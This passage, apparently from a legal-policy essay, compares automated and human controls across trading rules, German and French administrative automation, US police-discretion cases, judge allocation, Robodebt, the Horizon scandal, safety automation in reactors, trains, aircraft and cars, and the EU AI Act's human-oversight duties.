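EU law answers this kind of failure with both automatic and human controls. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has applied since January 2018 to investment firms that let a computer determine features of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human intervention. It requires them to test their programs away from the live market and to introduce them with preset limits. Once the programs are running, firms need three further safeguards:

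- **Automatic limits.** The firm's systems must block orders with unreasonable prices or excessive sizes before they leave. They must also disable a strategy that has repeated itself a set number of times, until a designated employee switches it back on.
- **Human monitoring.** The trader in charge must watch the activity as it happens, and so must someone in an independent risk control role. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.
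- **A way to cancel everything.** The firm must be able to withdraw all its unfilled orders from every market at once. The regulation calls this "kill functionality".

A trading firm's power to cancel is open, to some extent, to the same objection as an executive's. Traders have placed orders they never meant to fill, to give a false impression of demand, and then cancelled them. American and European law both ban this practice, which American lawyers call *spoofing*. But a firm needs a way to stop a malfunctioning program. Withdrawing its orders in an emergency also protects the people on the other side of the market, whereas an executive who cancels a plan usually does so for private gain.

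Knight averaged about 7,400 trades and $850,000 in losses every five seconds. Even an attentive person monitoring the trades would have acted too late to prevent the first losses, and only automatic limits could have contained them. But such limits can stop only what somebody thought to measure, whereas a person may notice that a market is behaving strangely even when every order is within the limits.

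An error at Citigroup's London trading arm in May 2022 tested both kinds of control under the British version of these rules. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares accidentally created an order for $444 billion. British regulators found that automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. The trader overrode a pop-up warning without having to read all the alerts in it, and the rest of the order went to a trading program. The program sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the error and cancelled the rest.

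The EU regulation makes such overrides harder. A program can stop trading in a fraction of a second without anyone's approval. But a firm may send an order that its limits have blocked only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade, after risk management staff have checked it and a designated person has authorized it.

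## Government decisions that leave officials no choice

A public authority has less freedom than a trading firm to choose which of its decisions to automate, because the law often tells its officials to use judgment. Public law connects automation with discretion in two opposite ways. Some statutes let a computer decide only where officials already had no choice. Other rules take a choice away from officials because they might abuse it, and many of these rules can be applied without a computer.

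### Germany's conditions for full automation

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed authorities to issue an "administrative act" entirely by automatic means. An administrative act is a binding decision in an individual case, such as a permit or a demand for payment. The section is one sentence long, as Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* shows, and it sets three conditions:

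1. Legislation must permit full automation for this kind of decision. An authority cannot buy the software and authorize itself to use it.
2. The official must have no discretion over what to do. A statute gives discretion if, for example, it says that an authority "may" close a noisy bar.
3. The official must have no *margin of appreciation*, which is latitude in judging whether a vague requirement is met. An examiner who grades an essay has this latitude, and a court will not normally grade the essay again.

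A routine tax assessment is a good candidate for automation. The tax office gets an employee's income from the employer, subtracts the allowances and applies the rates in the statute. An inspector cannot lower the bill out of sympathy for the employee.

A hardship waiver, by contrast, would fail the second condition. Under section 227 of the German tax code, the tax office *may* waive all or part of a debt if collecting it would be unfair in the individual case. If a flood has ruined a florist's shop, one office might cancel half the debt and another all of it, and both could be acting lawfully.

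Tax assessments have their own provision, section 155(4) of the tax code, which was the model for section 35a. Lawmakers first automated tax assessment and then extended the idea to social benefits and general administration (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, *Germany*, 2026). The tax provision is more loosely worded than section 35a and allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case.

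Section 35a's strictness makes decisions easier to check. If the law allows only one answer, a court can work out that answer and compare it with the computer's. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report one interpretation in which lawmakers wanted to limit full automation to simple cases that courts could review completely.

But even when officials have no discretion, a computer may be unable to make the decision. For example, a statute may require an authority to refuse a permit if a "prevailing public interest" weighs against it. Legally, there is only one correct answer, and a court can check it, but someone has to weigh the interests to find it. Conversely, an official may have discretion on paper when the facts leave only one lawful choice. Automation may then be permissible, although someone must first recognize that only one choice is lawful.

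The conditions also do little to account for unusual facts. For example, a form that asks only for income and family size will not record that a flood affected the applicant. The 2017 reform therefore obliged authorities to consider relevant facts that a person reports and the automated process would miss. In tax cases, software sets aside suspicious returns for an official to examine, using criteria that the tax authorities keep secret. Officials also examine some returns at random, and taxpayers can ask for individual treatment in a special section of the return.

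An authority that automates a decision without permission acts unlawfully, but the decision is not usually void. A court may let it stand if the breach made no difference to the result. The consequences can be more serious if the decision called for discretion, because nobody exercised the judgment the law required.

Authorities have so far made little use of section 35a. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration as examples of its use. Programs that only recommend a decision to an official are much more common, and German law places few restrictions on them. An authority can therefore avoid section 35a by having an official approve each recommendation, even though, as Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn, officials may stop using their discretion and accept whatever the program suggests. This is a serious gap if the section is meant to ensure that people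 make the judgments.

Bavaria has dropped the three conditions for its own authorities. Its 2022 digital act instead requires them to check their decision-making algorithms regularly for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness, and to offer people advice and hearings without a computer. This approach depends more on how well the authorities inspect their software, while the federal approach depends on lawmakers picking suitable tasks and gives less assurance that the program performs them correctly.

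### France and algorithms that change their own rules

France also lets public authorities make some decisions by algorithm alone, but it does not limit them to cases where the official has no choice. An amendment proposed in the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, came close to the German test. It would generally have limited these decisions to strictly applying legal rules to facts established in some other way.

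The law parliament passed in 2018 was broader, and its opponents challenged it before the Constitutional Council, which reviews French statutes. They argued that authorities would give up their power to assess individual situations. They also feared that a self-learning algorithm could revise its own rules, leaving an authority unable to know the basis for its own decisions.

The Council upheld the law on 12 June 2018, reasoning that the algorithm would assess each person by rules and criteria that the authority had defined in advance. Three safeguards mattered to it:

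- The authority must say in its decision that it used an algorithm, and explain the algorithm's main features on request. If it cannot do so without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone.
- People must be able to appeal to the authority, which may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone. They can also go to court.
- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

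The Council added that an authority must understand its algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain in detail how it treated a particular person. An authority therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's "control and validation".

This does not rule out every learned model. Suppose an authority trains a model on old applications, tests it and then freezes it. The model no longer changes, and the authority has approved the version in use. An authority that updates its model every month would have to validate it every month. Explaining the model's decisions is harder, because nobody wrote out its criteria. According to an explanatory note in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, the duty to explain would stop authorities from making automatic decisions with algorithms they no longer controlled, such as deep learning.

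The French approach allows an authority to turn its discretion into rules and then automate them. A town could decide in advance how many points to give a nursery applicant for siblings, income and distance. Parents can then check the criteria, but there is no longer an official who might have noticed that their case was different. The appeal is supposed to give them that chance again, but this works only if parents know about it and the person who hears it is willing to depart from the points.

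### Police stops and searches by routine

American courts have restricted police discretion for a different reason. An officer who may choose whom to stop can choose for bad reasons. In *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979), a patrolman had stopped a car to check the driver's license and registration, though he had seen no traffic offense and nothing suspicious. He smelled marijuana as he approached, saw some on the floor and arrested William Prouse, one of the people inside.

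The Supreme Court held that the stop violated the Fourth Amendment. It objected to the officer's "standardless and unconstrained discretion", and said police need reasonable suspicion to stop a particular driver for such a check. It suggested that they could question everyone at a roadblock instead. Justice Harry Blackmun added that they might stop every tenth car.

Justice William Rehnquist, the only dissenter, found it odd that police could stop all drivers but not some of them. A roadblock does more harm than selective stops if the harm is delay and fright, but his objection is weaker if the harm lies in how police choose whom to stop. A driver at a roadblock can see that the officer is stopping everyone, and has no reason to wonder whether they were stopped because of their race or their old car.

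The Court applied similar reasoning to inventory searches, in which police list the contents of an impounded car. They may do so without a warrant, to protect the owner's property and guard themselves against false claims of theft. But an officer who hopes to find drugs could call any search an inventory.

In *Colorado v. Bertine* (1987), police in Boulder arrested a man for drunk driving, opened a closed backpack in his van and found drugs. The Court upheld the search because the department had standard procedures for inventories and nobody had shown that the police acted in bad faith. The officers could choose whether to impound the van or park and lock it. The Court accepted this discretion as long as they followed standard criteria and did not base their choice on a suspicion that they would find evidence of a crime.

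In *Florida v. Wells* (1990), the Court ruled against police who had forced open a locked suitcase and found marijuana, because the highway patrol had no policy on closed containers. It held that inventory searches must follow a routine, so that they do not become a "ruse for a general rummaging". The policy need not require officers to open all closed containers or none, the Court said. It could let them open only those whose contents they cannot identify from the outside. Four justices agreed with the result but not with leaving officers this discretion.

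None of these rulings requires a machine. Officers can run a roadblock by stopping each car in turn, and they can record an inventory on a paper form. Strict orders to people are enough here, unlike in *Infopaq*, because the courts are worried about biased selection.

However, a fixed rule doesn't justify every search. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), police at drug checkpoints stopped a set number of cars and could not stop any out of sequence. The Court still found the checkpoints unconstitutional because their main purpose was ordinary crime control. Removing the officers' discretion kept them from singling people out, but the city still needed a better reason for the stops.

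Officials can also keep discretion that a rule doesn't reach. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Court held that an officer who has good grounds to believe that a driver committed a traffic offense may stop the car, whatever the officer's real motive. Most drivers eventually break some traffic rule, so an officer who wants to stop a particular car can follow it until the driver breaks one. *Prouse* therefore protects drivers much less than it appears to.

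### Choosing judges by rule or lottery

Courts face the same problem when they decide which judge hears a case. A court president who can pick the judge may be able to pick the result without speaking to that judge. Germany's constitution therefore entitles everyone to their "lawful judge". German courts adopt plans in advance that distribute cases by criteria such as the first letter of the defendant's name or the order of arrival. A court clerk can apply these fixed rules by hand.

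Parties can exploit a predictable rule. In 2021 companies filed more than a fifth of new American patent cases in Waco, Texas, where the court's rules sent nearly all of them to one judge, Alan Albright. Neither the judge nor the clerks had any say in the assignments, but the companies suing could choose Albright by filing in Waco. In July 2022 the district's chief judge ordered that such cases be assigned at random among twelve judges. A lottery removes the parties' choice as well as the court's, but it is harder to check than a rule based on the first letter of a name, because a single draw looks the same whether it was fair or rigged.

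Since 2018, a computer system run by Poland's Ministry of Justice has randomly assigned judges to most cases in the ordinary courts, taking account of how much work each judge is supposed to receive. The government presented it as a way to stop court presidents from steering cases to particular judges. For several years, the ministry refused to disclose how the algorithm worked. It published a description in 2021, after a civic group sued and won in the Supreme Administrative Court.

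Although the lottery limits discretion over individual cases, officials still decide which judges are in the draw. Court staff tell the system which judges are available and what share of cases each should receive, and court presidents can move judges between divisions. In 2018 the president of the regional court in Kraków transferred Waldemar Żurek, a prominent critic of the government's judicial reforms, out of an appeals division against his will, so that division's draws could no longer select him.

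Żurek became justice minister in July 2025 and that autumn reduced the role of the lottery. His regulation kept the draw for the judge who leads a case, but let court managers choose the other two members of a three-judge panel. The ministry expected appeals to move faster, because it is hard to find a date that suits three judges drawn at random. Critics objected that a statute requires random allocation and that the two chosen judges can outvote the one drawn by lot. The second objection is strong when a panel divides, though the leading judge usually studies the file most closely and has more influence than a single vote gives.

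### Robodebt and the averaged income

German law permits automation where the rule leaves officials no choice, and the calculation behind Australia's Robodebt scheme met that condition. Under Australian law, the amount of an unemployment benefit depends on what a person earns in each fortnight. From 2015 to 2019, the government looked for overpayments by comparing the income people had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the two differed and the person did not supply payslips or bank records, the system divided the tax figure by the number of fortnights it covered and treated the result as the person's income in each fortnight.

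Suppose the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight. A person can earn 100 dollars a fortnight without losing any benefit, and then loses 50 cents of it for each further dollar. (The real rates were more complicated.) The person has no work for 16 fortnights and claims the full benefit. Then they find a job, stop claiming and earn 2,600 dollars a fortnight for the other 10 fortnights of the year.

| | 16 fortnights without work | 10 fortnights in work |
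|---|---|---|
| Real income per fortnight | 0 | 2,600 |
| Benefit received per fortnight | 500 | 0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight (26,000 ÷ 26) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | 50 | No claim |

At an income of 1,000 dollars, the person's benefit would fall by half of 900 dollars, or 450, leaving 50. The system calculates that they were overpaid 450 dollars in each of the 16 fortnights and demands 7,200 dollars, although they owe nothing. Averaging is accurate for someone who earned the same amount all year, but many people claim unemployment benefits because their income has changed.

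Before Robodebt, officials sometimes used averages, but they also checked discrepancies themselves and could ask employers for payroll records. Robodebt left most of this work to the recipients, some of whom had to find payslips from years earlier. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

In 2021 Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had claimed at least 1.73 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people on this basis. It had collected about 751 million dollars from 381,000 of them, and had to pay it back. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, reported in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another 475 million dollars in compensation.

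The calculation had no lawful basis, because the statute tied the benefit to real fortnightly income and did not let the government substitute an average. Government lawyers had warned of this in 2014, before the scheme began. The annual figure was also an unsuitable input, because even an accurate one did not show when a person had earned the money. The program met the requirement of leaving officials no choice, but a German-style test would have helped only if someone had taken its first condition seriously and asked which law permitted the averaging.

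People could challenge their debts, but winning did not stop the scheme. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled more than once that an average could not by itself prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients rarely learned of the rulings and the government could continue the scheme against them. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, a recipient.

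### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In Britain, the Post Office treated a computer's figures as proof of crime. Subpostmasters, who run local branches under contract, used its Horizon accounting system from 1999. Horizon calculated how much cash a branch should hold. If the till held less, the Post Office demanded the difference, and in many cases prosecuted the subpostmaster. The Law Gazette reports that more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015.

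The problem with Horizon was its inputs, not the uncontroversial rule that a branch should hold what it has taken in minus what it has paid out. Software errors could make the system report shortfalls that did not exist. The High Court found in 2019 that the system had contained numerous defects and that staff at Fujitsu, the supplier, had been able to change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The figures that prosecutors presented as a machine's output could therefore include changes that a person had made.

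People made every important decision in these cases. Auditors visited the branches, prosecutors chose whom to charge, and juries heard evidence. They had plenty of discretion, but they relied on figures they could not check.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once required a party relying on computer evidence in English courts to show that nobody had used the computer improperly and that it had been operating properly. Parliament repealed the section in a 1999 act on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews English law, as Baroness Chakrabarti recounted in the House of Lords (*Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, Parallel Parliament, 2026). Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary (*Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, a 2025 government call for evidence).

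Subpostmasters could rarely find such evidence. They were neither computer experts nor forensic accountants, as Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that might have shown the faults. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000, though she had blamed Horizon throughout. She went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal cleared her and 38 others in April 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

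It is less clear how much the presumption contributed. According to Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, no lawyer or judge seems ever to have quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. The government blamed the convictions on deliberate failures to investigate Horizon and disclose its faults, which a different presumption might not have prevented. But a presumption can matter even if nobody quotes it, because prosecutors who don't have to prove that a computer works have less reason to look for its errors.

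### Attempts to change the presumption

The government asked for views on the presumption in January 2025. The research project Probable Futures replied that prosecutors and software developers should have to prove that a system is reliable, and that its known errors should count as evidence in a defendant's favor. More than a year later, the government had not changed the law. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the Lords he thought the government had put the matter in the "too hard to deal with" category (speech on Parallel Parliament).

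Chakrabarti had first proposed bringing back section 69, but it was a weak safeguard. In 1993 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted a store detective's testimony that a shop's till computer was working. A Post Office manager could probably have said much the same about Horizon in good faith.

On 10 March 2026 she proposed a different rule, which would have abolished the presumption. A court could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if it was reasonably satisfied that the evidence was reliable. This would have spared courts from examining every undisputed phone record and speed camera. She withdrew the amendment after the minister promised to keep working on the problem, which left the presumption in place. Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner, said he expected the minister to use the rules of criminal procedure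 instead of legislation (Parallel Parliament).

Arbuthnot cited a letter in which the minister had compared other countries' rules on digital evidence. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to pass formal tests before courts can rely on their output. He observed that criminal justice still functioned in these countries, which is a fair reply to the fear that any stricter rule would overwhelm the courts.

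Baroness Kidron asked in the same debate how a person could contest a computer's error without proper access to the system. Chakrabarti's rule would have helped a defendant who already suspected a fault, but courts would still have automatically admitted evidence that nobody challenged. A subpostmaster who believed the Post Office's assurances might have blamed a careless assistant and never challenged the evidence. To help that person, the rules would have to require the prosecution to hand over the system's error records without being asked.

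## Safety systems that must act without waiting for a person

Subpostmasters had weeks or months to dispute Horizon's figures, though they lacked the records they needed to do so. In some emergencies a person has only seconds, and safety law may require a machine to act first because even an excellent human decision would come too late.

The time available runs from the first sign of danger to the last moment when starting the response would still prevent harm. A person cannot be the main safeguard if:

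*time to notice + time to decide + time to act > time available*

Suppose a train is traveling at 30 meters a second, about 67 miles an hour, and needs 900 meters to stop. The driver first sees a stop signal 1,200 meters ahead. That leaves 300 meters, or 10 seconds, to apply the brakes. An attentive driver who takes two seconds to notice the signal, one to decide and one to act has six seconds to spare. A driver who looks at a phone for the first eight seconds brakes after 12, so the train passes the signal at about 17 miles an hour and stops 60 meters beyond it.

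The answer therefore depends on whose response time the designer uses in the inequality. A designer who assumes an attentive driver will conclude that the train needs no automatic brake, which is right on most days but can be wrong when the driver is inattentive.

When operators would have too little time to act, designers can automate the action or lengthen the time available. An American nuclear standard, ANS-58.8, uses measured response times to determine which safety actions operators may perform and which must be automatic. It also covers design changes that make automation unnecessary, according to its GlobalSpec listing. For example, a larger water tank might give operators another hour to start a pump.

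### Nuclear reactors

The inequality tests only whether a person is too slow, while American nuclear rules also address whether a machine is reliable. *Appendix A to Part 50—General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, a federal rule reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires a protection system that automatically keeps foreseeable disturbances, such as a power cut, from pushing the fuel past its limits. The system must also detect accidents and start the equipment that deals with them, such as emergency cooling pumps. One part, the reactor trip system, automatically triggers the control rods, according to the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator. The rods absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction.

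*Early initiation of safety systems*, written for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says that safety systems should keep a plant within safe limits for about 30 minutes without relying on an operator to start, adjust or disable them. Operators need this time because, when dozens of alarms are sounding, working out which button to press can take much longer than pressing it. They may still act sooner, as long as the plant's safety does not depend on it.

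Operators can also do harm by acting too soon. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, pumps started automatically to replace water escaping through a stuck valve. A misleading water level reading convinced the operators that the cooling system was too full, so they cut back the flow, and about half the core melted. The British guidance limits what a designer may count on, so it would not by itself prevent this kind of mistake.

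American rules restrict when staff may switch off parts of the protection system. In a common arrangement, four separate channels measure the same pressure and any two can shut the reactor down, so staff can take one out of service for testing while the other three keep working. In an emergency, a senior licensed operator may approve a departure from the plant's license conditions if public safety immediately requires it.

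The design criteria also assume that equipment will fail. No single failure may disable the protection system, and a loss of power must leave it in a safe or otherwise acceptable state. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so the rods drop into the core if the power fails. A reactor's owner must test the protection system regularly and plan for its failure, rather than presume that it works, as English courts did with Horizon.

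In February 1983, the automatic trip, which is meant to shut down the reactor in an emergency, failed twice within four days at the Salem plant in New Jersey. The second time, an operator shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds after the automatic signal. A federal rule adopted in 1984 requires pressurized water reactors, the most common type, to have separate equipment that automatically starts an emergency water supply if the trip fails. The rule, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, requires this equipment to be of a different kind from the trip system, so that the same defect is less likely to disable both. Operators had been a valuable backup at Salem, but the regulator did not want to depend on them again.

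### Trains

An attentive engineer usually has time to stop a train, so the main argument for automatic braking is that attention lapses. In September 2008, a commuter train engineer in Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal while sending text messages. His train hit a freight train, and 25 people died. Congress soon required an automatic braking system, called *positive train control*, on main lines that carry passengers or certain hazardous materials. Railroads finished installing it in 2020, five years after the original deadline.

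A computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position and speed, compares them with the signals and speed limits ahead, and calculates when the train must start braking. It warns the engineer first and applies the brakes if the engineer doesn't respond in time. The system must be able to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, unauthorized entry into work zones and movement through a wrongly set switch.

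The engineer still drives and may always go slower. The computer only prevents the engineer from exceeding a limit, much as a trading firm's automatic controls block an oversized order. The computer generally cannot detect a car stuck on a crossing, so the engineer must keep watching the track. The system also relies on people for some inputs, so if a crew confirms the wrong weight for a train, the computer may misjudge its stopping distance.

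A train crew can disable a system that fails during a trip, but must report it and continue under tighter speed restrictions. Federal rules separately forbid tampering with safety devices. Congress acted against tampering after a 1987 collision at Chase, Maryland, killed 16 people. A freight crew had run past a stop signal, and someone had muffled the warning whistle in their cab with tape.

### Aircraft

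On July 1, 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet approached each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss air traffic controller, handling two workstations alone, told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the planes' collision warning systems directed the airliner to climb and the cargo jet to descend. The Russian crew kept following the controller, who did not know what the systems had advised and repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided 36 seconds after the systems issued their advice, killing all 71 people on board.

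The Russian crew had enough time to save the aircraft and acted promptly, but they obeyed the wrong instruction. Lack of time therefore explains only part of the rule that followed. The two warning systems had exchanged signals so that one aircraft would climb and the other descend, and each crew's advice was safe only if the other crew did not do the opposite of its own advice. A pilot who uses independent judgment can cause a collision even if the other pilot maneuvers correctly.

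In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, made clear that pilots should follow the maneuver advised by their collision avoidance system even if a controller tells them otherwise. European rules now require this unless the maneuver would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports the system's advice, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

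The system detects the other aircraft and chooses the maneuver, but in most airliners a pilot still has to fly it. The pilot is therefore much like the clerk under strict orders, except that the pilot may disobey when obeying would be dangerous. Pilots can also switch the system to a mode that warns of traffic without advising a maneuver, for example after an engine failure, when the aircraft may be unable to climb. Since the Überlingen collision, engineers have made the software better at reversing its advice if one crew does the opposite of what it was told. This precaution is sensible because pilots under pressure sometimes break even a clear rule.

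### Cars that nobody has to watch

Trains and airliners still have someone at the controls who is supposed to pay attention. Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car passes the self-driving test only if it can travel safely and legally without one. The test also requires that someone designed or adapted the car to travel autonomously. A car does so if it meets two conditions:

- The car's equipment, and not a person, controls its motion.
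- Nobody monitors the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately.

A car fails the government's assessment if it is safe only because an alert driver corrects it. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The assessment covers particular places and conditions, so a car could pass for highways in dry weather but fail for a crowded town.

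The person in the driving seat becomes the *user-in-charge* when an approved self-driving feature is on. Under Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, this person commits no offense through the way the car drives, so they are not guilty if it runs a red light. They must still be fit and licensed to drive, and they remain responsible for unpaid tolls and for leaving the car parked illegally.

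The Act applies the time argument to the moment when the car hands back control. Where a car must be able to ask its user to take over, the government must set requirements to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that the user has enough time to prepare and do so. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime, and it must deal safely with a user who fails to respond. (An international regulation on automated lane keeping generally gives the driver at least 10 seconds, in which a car on a highway covers about 300 meters.)

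The user loses immunity once this period ends, unless the offense happens because the car didn't deal safely with the user's failure to respond. A user who takes over just before a crash also keeps immunity if the car had already caused the problem and the user then drives as well as a careful and competent driver would. Without that protection, a carmaker could shift the blame to the user by having the car return control a second before impact.

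To claim immunity in a criminal case, a user must prove that they were the user-in-charge and, usually, that the handover period had not ended. This could be difficult if the company holds the car's records, as the Post Office and Fujitsu held Horizon's. The Act lets the government write regulations that make companies share such information, so the difficulty will depend largely on what those regulations require.

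Responsibility for the driving passes largely to a company, which must ensure that the car continues to pass the test. The government can suspend or withdraw the approval if the car commits a traffic offense. If nobody in the car is in a position to drive, a licensed operator must detect problems during the journey and respond to them. A person may still watch remotely, but the car's moment-to-moment safety must not depend on that person.

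None of this protects anyone yet, because the provisions on the self-driving test and the approval of cars were not in force in June 2026. The government also cannot approve a car until Parliament has accepted a statement of safety principles, and without an approved car there can be no user-in-charge. The government expects to put the statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA. It aims to implement the Act that same year, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*. Most of the separate rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on May 15, 2026, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported in October that companies were testing cars in the city, but that no fully driverless passenger service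 had started in Europe.

The principles must be designed to make cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government's consultation on them, cites research by the American robotaxi company Waymo, which found 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than with average drivers over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. This is strong evidence against keeping an average driver at the wheel where Waymo operates, but weaker evidence about the legal standard, because average drivers include drunk and distracted ones. The London Assembly also doubts that results from American cities will apply to London's complex roads.

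The draft principles do not cover the return of control to the user, which is when a car with a user-in-charge most depends on human response time. The government plans to regulate this separately.

### Automatic couplers and railway injuries

Jones uses the 1893 American law on railway couplers to warn against assuming that automation makes work safer. Workers had stood between freight cars to join them by hand, and a moving car could crush a worker's hand or kill him. Automatic couplers lock when the cars meet. Yet after railroads installed them, along with better brakes, a larger share of employees were killed or injured than in 1894.

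Heavier traffic may explain some of the rise. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator at the time, recorded about 80 billion ton-miles of freight (one ton-mile is one ton carried one mile) in 1894 and 175 billion in 1904. Dividing the commission's casualty figures by this traffic gives different results from Jones's rates per employee.

| | 1894 | 1904 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
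| Employees killed | 1 in 428 | 1 in 357 | Up 20% |
| Employees injured | 1 in 33 | 1 in 19 | Up about 70% |
| Deaths per billion ton-miles | 23 | 21 | Down 8% |
| Injuries per billion ton-miles | 292 | 384 | Up 32% |

On this measure, heavier traffic could explain the whole rise in deaths but not the rise in injuries. But tonnage is an imperfect measure of danger, because railroads were running larger cars in longer trains, so the number of trains grew more slowly than the weight they carried. The starting year was also a depression year with unusually light traffic.

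Better reporting probably explains part of the rise in injuries. A railroad can overlook a crushed finger much more easily than a death, and recorded injuries rose far more than deaths. In 1901 Congress also began requiring railroads to report accidents every month under oath. But these totals don't show how much of the rise came from better reporting and how much from more injuries.

Coupling accidents are a more direct test of the law. Coupling and uncoupling injured more than 11,000 workers in 1893. Within about a decade, the annual number had fallen by more than half, although railroads employed many more people. Automatic couplers seem to have made this task much safer, while other dangers of railway work increased.

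Jones is right that a mechanical fix did not make railway work safe overall. Employee casualties fell by 75 percent between 1920 and 1940, after railroads adopted broader safety programs and Congress required standards for equipment and inspections. The figures give much less support to the stronger claim that compulsory couplers backfired.

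## AI laws that require human oversight

Lawmakers who regulate AI have mostly worried that a machine may make mistakes a person could notice, whereas engineers let a machine act first where a person would be too slow. The European Union's 2024 AI Act therefore requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers, grades exams or helps to assess asylum claims, as well as AI safety components in products such as elevators.

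The Act divides the work between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. If a supermarket chain buys software that ranks job applicants, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

### What the provider must build

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build safeguards into the software, such as a screen that explains each ranking. It can also specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, such as a second look at rejected applicants. Either way, the people in charge must be able to do five things, which the European Commission's *Article 14* lists in the version of July 2026:

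- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to spot faults. A manager might need to know that the software handles career breaks badly.
- Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it.
- Interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 could mean an 80 percent chance of doing the job well, or a better result than 80 percent of applicants.
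- Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The provider must make all this possible only "as appropriate and proportionate". The article does not require the overseer to look at every output, so for some systems it may be enough for a manager to watch the weekly figures and be able to open any application.

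This flexibility makes the duty hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to set clear standards for when oversight is effective or when overseers recognize their own automation bias. The supermarket chain can show that its managers took a course on automation bias, but that is poor evidence that they would notice a bad ranking. American nuclear designers use measured response times before they rely on an operator, but Article 14 contains no comparable figure.

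A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each checker wrongly accepts one false match in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only one in a hundred. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph will tend to make the same mistake, so the real benefit is smaller. Under the Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, both checkers may also come from one organization, and one of them may be the system's operator.

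Police, border, migration and asylum authorities need not follow the two-person rule if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This exception isn't limited to emergencies, when an officer may have no time to find a colleague. These authorities are among the most likely users of the technology, and a false match can lead to someone being wrongly detained. The exception therefore removes the second check where a mistake may do the most harm.

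### The deployer's duties and the new dates

Article 26 contains most of the deployer's duties. The supermarket chain must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and ensure any input data under its control are relevant and representative enough. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk as defined in the Act, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the regulator. It must also tell applicants that it is using the software on them.

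The words "authority" and "support" matter because an employee who must clear 300 applications a day has little power over the result, whatever controls the software provides. But the article lets the chain organize its own staff and sets no limit on their workload.

Police who search recorded footage for a suspect's face also generally need authorization, either in advance or within 48 hours, from a court or another authority whose decisions courts can review. If the authority refuses, they must stop the search and delete the data. They may not base a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on the software's output, so one person must still judge the match first, even where national law has dropped the two-person rule.

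None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in many regulated products. By August 2027 the Commission must identify products whose own safety rules protect people equally well. It may limit parts of the AI Act, including Article 14, for those products.

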